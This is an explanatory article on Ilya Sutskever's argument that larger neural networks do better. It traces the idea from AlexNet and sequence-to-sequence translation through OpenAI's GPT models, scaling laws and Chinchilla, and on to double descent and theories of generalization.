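# Ilya Sutskever on Scaling, and His Part in OpenAI's GPT Research

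## The claim that larger networks do better, and its first evidence

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who works on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognizers. He studied in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, worked as a researcher at Google, and in 2015 co-founded OpenAI, where he became chief scientist. He left in May 2024, and Business Insider reported that he announced a new venture, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), on June 19.

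From about 2010, Sutskever argued that neural networks work better when researchers make them larger and train them on more examples with more computing power, without changing the method much. Most researchers in the field were pursuing other approaches at the time. OpenAI's GPT models later became the largest test of the idea.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. The weights are the network's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of its size.

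At first the parameters are random and the output is useless. Training uses examples to improve the parameters. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "leopard". The network gives a probability to every possible label, and the loss measures how badly it did. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability on the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

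A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every parameter at once, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) nudges each parameter the other way:

w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a parameter, L is the loss on a small batch of examples, and ε sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many times. Compute is the total calculation, which grows with the number of parameters and the number of examples. Scaling means increasing parameters, data and compute together.

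A low loss on the training examples is useful only if the network also generalizes, meaning that it does well on examples outside its training set. A network overfits when it matches its training examples so closely, including their accidental features, that it does worse on new ones.

### Three claims that travel together

"Bigger is better" can mean at least three things. The first, about representation, is that some setting of a large enough network's parameters solves the problem. The second, about training, is that ordinary SGD, starting from random parameters, will find such a setting. The third, about scaling, is that results keep improving as parameters, data and compute grow.

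Training can fail to find a solution that a network is able to represent. In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post of January 2015, Sutskever described trying to train a network on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A modest network can represent the answer. He got training to work for 25 bits and for 29, but never for 31, though he added that he wasn't calling it impossible.

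Sutskever made the claims about representation and training early and repeatedly. In a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said he became convinced in 2010 or 2011, when his fellow student James Martens invented a new training method, the Hessian-free optimizer, and used it to train a 10-layer network from scratch. Until then, many researchers had trained deep networks one layer at a time. In August 2015, Sutskever told the interviewer Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that someone who trains a very large, deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed".

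He knew he had no proof of this. In the January 2015 post he pointed out that finding the best parameters is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows a fast method that works in every case. He added that the problem is NP-hard for some datasets even when the network has just three hidden units. SGD gets good results anyway. In remarks from the same year, which Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* reproduces, he called this "an empirical fact" and said that no theorem predicts it. He guessed that SGD picks up the most obvious correlations in the data, then builds on those to reach subtler ones. Parity has no obvious correlations to start from, which would explain why his attempts at it failed.

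The scaling claim was vaguer in these years. Sutskever and his co-authors reported in 2012 that their results had improved as their network grew, and they expected faster hardware and bigger datasets to bring further improvement. They gave no formula for how much doubling a network's size would help. Gwern Branwen stated the strongest version of the claim much later, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He described intelligence as simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale, which goes well beyond what Sutskever claimed in his 2012 and 2014 papers.

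### The argument from the brain

Sutskever based the representation claim partly on the speed of neurons. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second. People can recognize a face or an object in roughly a tenth of a second, enough time for a neuron to fire about 10 times. So the brain must do this in about 10 steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel at each one. A 10-layer network also takes 10 steps, each done in parallel. Sutskever concluded that a large 10-layer network with the right parameters can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds. He told Beyer that he had seen a paper on this argument from the early 1980s.

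The brain also gives an upper limit on how large a network needs to be. Many methods can in principle solve any problem by memorizing the answer to every possible input, but the memory and data they need grow exponentially. The brain is large but not exponentially large, so a network of manageable size should exist for anything a person can do at a glance.

All this assumes that an artificial unit can do about as much in one step as a real neuron. Sutskever acknowledged that real neurons might turn out to be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less, and he called the conclusion a plausible hypothesis, "not scientific fact". If a neuron does in one firing what takes several layers of artificial units, 10 layers are too few. The count of 10 is also rough because it is based on how often one neuron can fire, while the relevant quantity is how long a signal takes to pass from one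 neuron to the next. In practice, people chose the number of layers by trial and error. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, an account of a talk Sutskever gave while at Google, reported that 8 to 10 layers worked well and that there was little theoretical explanation for this. By early 2015 the best object recognizers had 20 to 25 layers.

The argument also doesn't address the data needed to learn a skill. It is based on the number of steps a person needs to use one, but a person who recognizes a face in a tenth of a second has had years of practice, with a brain that evolution had already shaped.

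To estimate how much data a network needs, Sutskever relied on a separate mathematical result from a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Roughly, if a learner chooses among K possible functions, its error on the training set will be close to its error on new cases once the number of training cases exceeds log K by a small constant factor. A network with N parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most 2^(32N) functions, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 32N. So a network shouldn't overfit much once it has more than about 32N training cases, or 4N if only four bits of each parameter really matter. This is reassuring for anyone with enormous amounts of data, but neither of Sutskever's two famous early systems had nearly that much.

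### What other researchers expected

Before 2012, most computer vision researchers thought people had to design vision systems by hand. An expert would decide which edges, textures and color patterns to measure, and a fairly simple learning program would sort images by those measurements. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their ImageNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, on the grounds that a system that learned everything from examples gave no insight into how to design one.

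Neural networks had caused great excitement in the 1980s and then disappointed, which gave the skeptics some support. Many researchers concluded that deep networks were too hard to train. According to the prologue, the problem was instead a shortage of labeled data and computing power. Another reason for doubt was the standard worry from statistics that a model with far more parameters than examples should overfit, because it has room to memorize them all.

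### AlexNet

The first big test was the annual image recognition contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Entrants had about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described the network now called AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had about 60 million parameters and 650,000 units in eight layers, five of them convolutional, meaning they slide the same small filters across the whole image. Krizhevsky wrote the fast code that let it run on graphics processors (GPUs), and training took five to six days on two of them. Each GPU had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of the network on each.

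The figure people usually quote, 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up, comes from seven networks averaged together.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| One network with an extra layer, first trained on 15 million images | 16.6% |
| Average of seven networks, two of them first trained on 15 million images | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | 26.2% |

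The official ImageNet results for 2012 list the 15.3% entry as using extra training data and the 16.4% entry as using only the supplied data. The runner-up, a team from Tokyo, combined several sets of hand-designed image features. On equal data, the gap between the two teams was about 10 points, and even a single network would have won easily.

Sutskever explained why it worked in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in March 2023. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), about two years before the contest he had reached what he called "an irrefutable argument". He reasoned that a large, deep network can represent a good solution, that finding it takes a big dataset and a lot of compute, and that Martens had shown that training could work. He said ImageNet looked impossibly hard to everyone, but a large convolutional network "must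 succeed if you just can have the compute".

He was speaking 11 years after the fact, and the word "irrefutable" is too strong. The argument doesn't guarantee that training will work on a new problem, and in 2015 he had written that it is impossible to know in advance whether a deep network will solve a given one. He also told Huang that the rival methods of the day couldn't represent a good solution no matter how they were configured. In his 2015 post he wrote, more accurately, that those methods can represent one but may need an exponential amount of data to do it. Still, the core of the story matches what he told Beyer in 2015, well before the GPT models.

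The worry about overfitting turned out to be partly right. By the 32N rule, AlexNet's 60 million parameters required about 1.9 billion training cases, and even the 4N version required 240 million. It had 1.2 million. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported substantial overfitting until they trained on random crops and mirror images, shifted the colors, and used dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training. With these measures the network generalized well, which the parameter count alone would not have predicted. In his 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever called his early theory "very incomplete" and said that the excess of parameters "didn't really figure much" in his thinking. A fuller answer came later from research on double descent, in which error on new cases rises and then falls again as networks grow.

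### Translation, and the talk of 2014

AlexNet took an image of fixed size and returned one label, but sentences and their translations vary in length. In 2014, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, then at Google, handled this variation in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* by using two LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory as they go. One LSTM read an English sentence and turned it into a list of 8,000 numbers. The other used those numbers to produce the French translation, word by word.

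The model had 384 million parameters and four layers in each LSTM. It trained for about 10 days on eight GPUs, using 12 million sentence pairs. Five such models averaged together scored 34.81 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation overlaps with a human one, compared with 33.30 for a conventional phrase-based system. When the five networks re-ranked candidate translations from the conventional system, the score rose to 36.5, just short of the best known result, 37.0.

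This was a narrower win than AlexNet's. A single network scored only 30.59, below the conventional system. Feeding in the English words in reverse order put the start of the English sentence close to the start of the French one, which raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6, a larger gain than the final margin of victory. Sutskever and colleagues did find that depth helped, with each added layer cutting perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by nearly 10%.

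The paper's introduction is bolder than its results. Sutskever and his coauthors wrote that if a good parameter setting exists, backpropagation "will find these parameters and solve the problem", as long as the labeled data contain enough information to determine them. Sutskever made the same argument on December 9, 2014, in *Oral Session 4* of NIPS, the main machine learning conference. He told the audience that a big dataset and a very big network guarantee success.

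That is the version people remember, but it omits some conditions. *Success is the only possible outcome* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), a set of Toronto lecture slides credited to Sutskever, gives a fuller version, in which success is guaranteed with a large enough network, labeled training set and GPU budget. This version is hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on one of the three being too small. Sutskever was more modest in his blog post a month after the talk. He advised training a large, deep network until it solves the problem, and wrote that "it probably will".

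### How much two successes could prove

AlexNet was strong evidence against the belief that vision needs hand-designed features, because it won a public contest by a huge margin and the organizers held the test labels. The translation result showed that a similar method could work on a very different problem. The argument from the brain doesn't obviously cover translation, since people need more than a tenth of a second to translate a long sentence.

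The evidence for scaling itself was thin. Both papers compared a large network with a different kind of system, so the comparisons can't show how much of the gain came from size. The AlexNet paper's closest thing to a controlled test compared the full network with one that had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The full network's top-5 error was 1.2 points lower, but the two had about the same number of parameters, because most parameters were in other layers. The network trained on the extra 15 million images also had an extra layer, so its improvement can't be credited to data alone.

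People no longer had to design the features, but they still designed some of the structure. Krizhevsky and colleagues said that ImageNet was too small to specify the task fully, and that a convolutional network makes up for this with built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related. Reversing the English words was also a human idea.

Both systems also needed millions of examples labeled with the right answers, which most problems don't have. In 2015, Beyer asked Sutskever about learning from unlabeled data. Sutskever replied that he couldn't even say what one should want from it, though he was convinced the explanation was "right under our noses".

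## What Sutskever did in the work from GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI got around the shortage of labeled examples by training networks to predict the next word in a document. The document already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. OpenAI built a series of these models between 2017 and 2023. Sutskever wrote the first paper with two coauthors, and he was among more than 200 people credited on the last.

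| Model | Parameters | Training text | Main result | Sutskever's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sentiment neuron" model (2017) | About 82 million | 82 million Amazon reviews | One unit tracked whether a review was favorable | Last of 3 authors |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | About 7,000 unpublished books | New records on 9 of 12 language tasks | Last of 4 authors |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Web pages linked from Reddit | Attempted tasks it had no specific training for | Last of 6 authors |
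| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | Picked up tasks from a few examples in its input | 30th of 31 authors; "early advocate" and adviser |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed mix of public and licensed data | Top 10% on a simulated bar exam | "Additional contributions" |

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly one character) of Amazon product reviews. The network was a variant of the LSTM, which Sutskever had used for translation, and had a single layer of 4,096 units. They trained it on one pass through the reviews, which took about a month on four GPUs, without labels showing which reviews were favorable.

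The researchers then trained a simple classifier to judge film reviews from the values of those units. It scored 91.8% on a standard test, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. Almost all of the useful information was in one unit. On a different set of film reviews, that unit alone was enough to classify 92.3% correctly, and using all 4,096 raised the figure only to 92.9%. The model wrote favorable customer reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value and complaints when they fixed it at a negative one.

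Radford and colleagues called the reason for this an open question. Their best guess was that a reviewer's mood helps predict what the reviewer will write next. Sutskever later developed this idea into a broader theory of next-word prediction.

The experiment used one large model, so it couldn't show how much the model's size contributed. The researchers also found what they called a "capacity ceiling". On Yelp reviews, giving the classifier 10,000 times as many labeled examples improved its accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and a simple method based on counting common phrases did slightly better. The researchers suggested trying larger models, better designs and more varied text.

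### GPT-1 and GPT-2

GPT-1 followed most of that advice. Alec Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever replaced the LSTM with a transformer, a Google design that processes all the words of a passage in parallel and learns which earlier words matter for each prediction. They first trained it to predict the text of books, a stage called pre-training. Then they fine-tuned it by training it a little more on labeled examples of a particular task. Researchers no longer had to design a new network for every task, but they still needed thousands of labeled examples each time.

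With GPT-2, Radford, Sutskever and four colleagues tried to do without those examples. The model had about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1, and its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. The researchers described a task in the input and had GPT-2 continue the text. It could do tasks this way, but often badly. For example, it answered 4% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

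GPT-2 was larger than GPT-1 and was trained on different text, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence about the effect of size alone. But the GPT-2 team also trained three smaller versions on GPT-2's training text, and the larger models predicted that text better. This was a cleaner test of scaling than anything in Sutskever's papers of 2012 and 2014.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on the improvement. They trained many transformers, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and fitted formulas to the results. Such a formula is called a scaling law. When data and training time are plentiful, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N like this:

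L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 1.93, which is 16% lower, for one with 15 billion. Ten times the parameters always multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, whatever the starting size. The loss is the same −log p as before, averaged over many tokens (words or pieces of words), so a loss of 2.30 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 10%, and 1.93 means about 14%.

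The loss falls steadily but slowly as models grow, and halving it would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues expected the formula to fail eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly. Their equations began to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, though they warned that this figure could be off by a factor of ten.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a transformer's shape mattered much less than its size. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss. For transformers at least, that fits Sutskever's view that size matters more than clever design. The paper left open how much a lower loss would improve a model's performance on useful tasks.

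Sutskever is not one of the paper's ten authors, though people often credit him with these laws. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Dario Amodei guided it. Sutskever is one of 11 people thanked in the acknowledgments for discussions and for comments on drafts. Joel Hestness and colleagues had already fitted such curves in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues cited that work as perhaps the closest to their own.

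### GPT-3, and what it got wrong

GPT-3 was a bet that the trend would continue well beyond the range that Kaplan and colleagues had measured. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They put a handful of worked examples in the model's input, followed by a new case, without changing its parameters. On the TriviaQA quiz, the largest model scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched the best systems fine-tuned for the task.

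On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size, and larger models often gained more from the examples. Some tasks hardly benefited. On ANLI, where a model must judge whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The researchers also found that a bug had left some test material in the training text. Training the model again would have cost too much, so they dropped the worst-affected tests and checked the rest for inflated scores.

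The design had a bigger flaw. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model more than five times larger on only about twice as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

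They traced the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Researchers usually lower it over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, whatever the amount of data. A model partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs looked less effective than they were. Kaplan's team had also relied on smaller models.

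To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%.

By this standard GPT-3 had far too little data. It trained on 300 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues gave two estimates for a model of its size, 3.7 trillion and over 4.2 trillion. Their results are usually summarized as 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. Under that rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost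 of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on much more text.

Chinchilla corrected earlier guidance on how to scale models but did not weaken the case for scaling them. In one respect, the new guidance was closer to what Sutskever had argued in 2014, when he called for a big dataset as well as a big network.

### Predicting GPT-4

By GPT-4, OpenAI was using scaling laws to plan its training runs. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team describes fitting this formula to the results of small models:

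L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the compute spent on training, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The team worked out a, b and c from the small models, which used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, they calculated GPT-4's final loss without using the run's partial results. The prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming skill, measured by the share of short problems it would solve. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Performance on some other tasks was harder to forecast, including tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed that trend on one of these tasks and did well.

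This numerical prediction is much stronger evidence than AlexNet or the translation system provided, because the team made it before seeing the result. But it is hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or the amount of compute, and the predicted loss was for the company's private code.

### Who did what

The most useful record of credit is the contribution statement in the GPT-3 paper. In it, Brown and colleagues describe Sutskever as "an early advocate for scaling large generative likelihood models", meaning models that learn to assign high probability to real data. They also write that he advised five people, including Radford; Prafulla Dhariwal, who wrote an early version of the code; and Rewon Child, who worked on splitting the model across many processors.

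Others did the central work:

- Amodei designed and led the research.
- Kaplan and McCandlish made the original prediction that a giant language model would keep improving, and used scaling laws to guide its size and data.
- Radford had first shown that language models can learn from a few examples in their input.
- Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and several colleagues built and trained the models.

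Sutskever isn't among the ten people listed as having written the paper.

The GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers have no such statement of contributions. Both list Radford first, as the sentiment paper does, and Sutskever last. Last place often goes to the senior person who supervised a project. On the GPT-3 paper it went to Amodei, who led the work, and Sutskever was second to last. His place on the two earlier papers suggests a senior role, but author order alone can't show what he did.

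For GPT-4, OpenAI credited Jakub Pachocki as overall lead for pre-training. Radford worked on data and on the part of the model that handles images. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish had left by then to help found Anthropic, a rival company. OpenAI listed Sutskever under "Additional contributions", with Sam Altman, Mira Murati and three other people, without describing what any of them did.

These documents record well who wrote code or ran experiments, but they are a poor guide to who persuaded a laboratory to spend its money on one idea for years. As chief scientist, Sutskever was well placed to do that. The word "early" in the GPT-3 statement supports this view of his role, but the statement gives no date or example. It also remains unclear how much of the direction came from him and how much from Radford, whose experiments began the series, or from Amodei, who turned it into a very large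 project.

### The case for a big computer

Sutskever's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's argument over funding. In 2017 an OpenAI system beat a top professional at Dota 2, a complex video game, in a livestreamed match in Seattle. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training adjusts it according to its score. Over the following weeks, OpenAI's founders discussed how to pay for far more computing power.

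Sutskever testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that for Sutskever, the Dota 2 victory began the discussion of whether to create a for-profit company. "To make progress in AI, you need a big computer," he told the jurors. He reasoned that the brain is also a big computer, with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses connecting them. WIRED reported that he compared the effect of more compute to "the difference between an ant and a cat".

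His older argument from the brain was about how many layers a network needs and relied on the speed of neurons, while this one relies on the number of connections. If a synapse is roughly like a parameter, the brain has about 570 times as many parameters as GPT-3. The comparison is loose and doesn't establish how much compute a useful system needs. Dota 2 is also a limited guide to language models, because a game can supply endless practice and a clear score.

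Other founders reached the same conclusion about cost. In a 2018 email quoted by O'Brien, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". Microsoft later invested billions. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that OpenAI had promised far more powerful systems if it got more data and computing power, and that most people at Microsoft were very skeptical.

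The need for a big computer explains why OpenAI needed money, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had to become a for-profit company to get it, or how much the prospect of profit influenced the decision. The jury never ruled on that, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Sutskever was also describing events from nearly nine years earlier, and he had a large financial interest in the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), he confirmed the value of his shares during the same testimony, on May 11.

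### Becoming less open

The belief in scale also made openness look risky. If a powerful system mostly needs size, anyone with enough hardware can build one from published methods. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever emailed Musk and the other founders his worry that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enormous computing power build unsafe AI. In the same email, to which Musk replied "Yup", Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer, and that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, which didn't require sharing the science.

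OpenAI became less open in steps. In February 2019 it described GPT-2 publicly but released only the smallest version, saying that people might use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It offered GPT-3 as a paid service without releasing the parameters. With GPT-4 it also withheld the model's size, training data and training method.

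Sutskever defended the change in an interview with The Verge in March 2023. He said of OpenAI's earlier policy of publishing freely, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected AI to become so powerful that releasing it openly would be plainly unwise.

Critics replied that secrecy also served OpenAI's commercial interests, and the company's own explanation partly supports them. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" as well as safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. In the Verge interview, Sutskever said that competition was the more important reason at that point and that safety would matter more later. Secrecy also prevented outside researchers from examining the training data or repeating the scaling prediction.

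Still, Sutskever made the safety argument in 2016, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, so he didn't invent it to protect a product. In the same email, he gave recruiting as a practical reason to stay open in the meantime.

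## Why larger networks generalize: double descent, prediction and compression

The GPT models predicted text better as they grew, and scaling laws described how fast they improved but not why. According to statistics textbooks, a model with more parameters than training examples should overfit. Sutskever worked on this puzzle by co-authoring experiments on double descent, a pattern in which error rises and then falls again as networks grow, and by arguing that predicting data well requires understanding it.

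### The textbook objection

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) used curve fitting to illustrate the problem in a blog post on their paper *Deep Double Descent*. They took points from a cubic curve and added a little noise to each. A straight line misses many of the points, and a cubic fits well. Polynomials of higher degree make worse predictions, and the predictions are terrible when the polynomial has just enough terms to pass through every noisy point. The usual advice is to use far fewer terms than that.

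Researchers who train neural networks routinely ignore this advice. Image networks often have enough parameters to memorize even randomly assigned labels, yet the larger ones tend to do better. Nakkiran and colleagues got a similar result by raising the degree of the polynomial to 1,000. The curve still passed through every point, but it followed the true cubic quite closely between them. With that many terms, many polynomials fit the points, and gradient descent found a smooth one.

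The result depends on how one writes the polynomial. When a reader rescaled the terms to remove a built-in preference for low degrees, the high-degree curve overfitted badly. The researchers agreed that the choice matters, but in their own check a rescaled curve of degree 10,000 still had a much lower test error than one of degree 20.

### The double descent experiments

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the pattern in 2018 and found it in fairly simple models. The 2019 paper looked for it in modern networks. Sutskever, who was at OpenAI, wrote it with five Harvard researchers. One of them, Nakkiran, did part of the work as an intern at OpenAI.

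Nakkiran and colleagues trained a plain five-layer convolutional network and ResNet18, a standard 18-layer design, to classify images. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. They also trained transformers to translate between languages. They varied the size of each network by changing the width of its layers.

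In many runs, the researchers assigned wrong labels to as many as 20% of the training images. They chose these labels at random once and kept them throughout training. This label noise makes overfitting easier to see, because a network that fits every training label has to memorize the wrong ones.

The number of parameters doesn't settle whether a network can fit its data, because longer training also helps. So the researchers defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a whole training procedure T, which includes the network, the optimizer and the number of steps:

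EMC(T) = the largest n for which T, given n random training examples, reaches an average training error of at most ε

They set ε at 0.1. Suppose a procedure has an EMC of 20,000. With 100,000 training examples, it can't come close to fitting them, and the hypothesis is that a larger network will do better on new cases. With 2,000 examples, it fits them easily, and a larger network should again do better. With about 20,000 examples, a larger network might do better or worse.

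The experimental results mostly matched this. On CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, the test error of ResNet18 fell as the network got wider, rose to a peak near the width at which it could just fit the training set, and fell again. Without label noise, the test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off instead of peaking. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, a peak appeared even without added noise.

Training time had a similar effect. Over thousands of passes through training data with label noise, a large network's test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting the data, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could barely fit the data by the end of training never reached the second fall, so it did best when training stopped early.

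More data could also hurt. Extra examples usually lower the error, but fitting them all takes a larger network, so the peak moves toward larger sizes. A network that was past the peak can then end up on it. Translation models in a range of intermediate sizes did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

### Why there is a peak

The researchers' informal explanation is that a network just large enough to fit its data has essentially one way to do so, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels spoils that solution everywhere. A much larger network has many solutions that fit the same data, and some of them fit the wrong labels with little harm. They wrote that they didn't yet understand why SGD finds those solutions.

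For linear regression, the mathematics is clearer. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), Nakkiran kept the number of parameters d fixed and varied the number of examples n. Assume that the inputs are independent Gaussian random numbers, that the noise has variance σ², and that the method picks the smallest solution when many fit. The expected error due to noise is then σ²n/(d − n − 1) when n is below d − 1, and σ²d/(n − d − 1) when n is above d + 1. With 1,000 parameters, this gives:

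| Training examples | Error due to noise, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |

When n equals d, there are as many equations as unknowns. Only one solution fits exactly, and small errors in the data can make it very inaccurate.

Double descent conflicts with the simplest version of "bigger is better". As Nakkiran and colleagues pointed out, it rules out a general theorem that making a network slightly wider, or adding one more training example, never hurts. Double descent is compatible with Sutskever's older advice to use a very large network, because the harm occurs at intermediate sizes.

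But the experiments describe a pattern without explaining it. They also don't establish a scaling law, because they give no formula for how far error falls after the peak or how much compute that takes. The hypothesis is imprecise too, since the researchers had no rule for how far from the peak is far enough and couldn't say in general how wide the risky range would be.

Double descent also has little to do with how OpenAI trained GPT-3. The second fall in error begins once a network fits its training data almost perfectly. Developers usually train large language models on most of their text only once or a few times, so the models stay far from a perfect fit. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter, while AlexNet had one image for every 50 parameters. By Sutskever's counting rule, AlexNet is harder to explain, but the rule assumes that examples are independent, and neighboring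 words aren't.

### Critics of the peak

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions how much double descent matters in practice. Researchers don't expect a peak when they use early stopping and similar safeguards, and scaling studies of language models generally haven't shown one.

A well-tuned penalty on large parameter values can also remove double descent. Nakkiran, Prayaag Venkat, Sham Kakade and Tengyu Ma proved in 2020 that, in certain linear models, the best-tuned penalty makes test error fall steadily as the number of parameters or the amount of data increases. They saw similar behavior in neural networks.

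Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argued in 2023 that in simpler models the second descent comes from how researchers draw the graph. In one well-known example, experimenters enlarge a single decision tree until it fits the training data, then add more trees and average their predictions. The graph shows both changes on one axis, as if they were the same kind of complexity. When Curth and her colleagues instead measured how many parameters a model effectively uses on new cases, the curve had the textbook U shape. They didn't analyze deep networks, so the 2019 results still need an explanation.

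Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, offers one that covers neural networks and simpler models alike. He argues that good generalization comes from a "soft inductive bias", a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out complicated ones. For a polynomial with coefficients w_j, one can minimize

−log p(data | w) + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1

The penalty grows with the degree j, so high-degree terms are used only if they improve the fit enough. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial, whatever the amount of data. This also explains why the degree-1,000 curve stopped working well when the reader removed its preference for low degrees.

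Wilson supports the idea with a long-established theorem. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here P is the probability that someone assigned, before seeing the data, to the function that training found. If K functions are equally likely, log(1/P) is log K, the quantity behind Sutskever's counting rule. One can instead give more probability to functions with short descriptions. The bound then depends on the trained network's compressed size, however many parameters it has.

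With a million examples and δ at 1%, if a network compresses to 10,000 bits, its error on new cases is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. If the network needs 60 million separate 32-bit numbers, the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem explains why a compressible network generalizes, but not why training a huge network should produce a compressible one. Researchers are still working on this connection, for instance in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), and Wilson doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood.

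### Predicting the criminal's name

Sutskever gave his best-known argument about prediction in his March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the next word is that name. Sutskever argued that a reader has to understand the story to predict the name well. Text is a trace of the world that produced it, so a network that predicts text more accurately must learn more about the people and events behind it.

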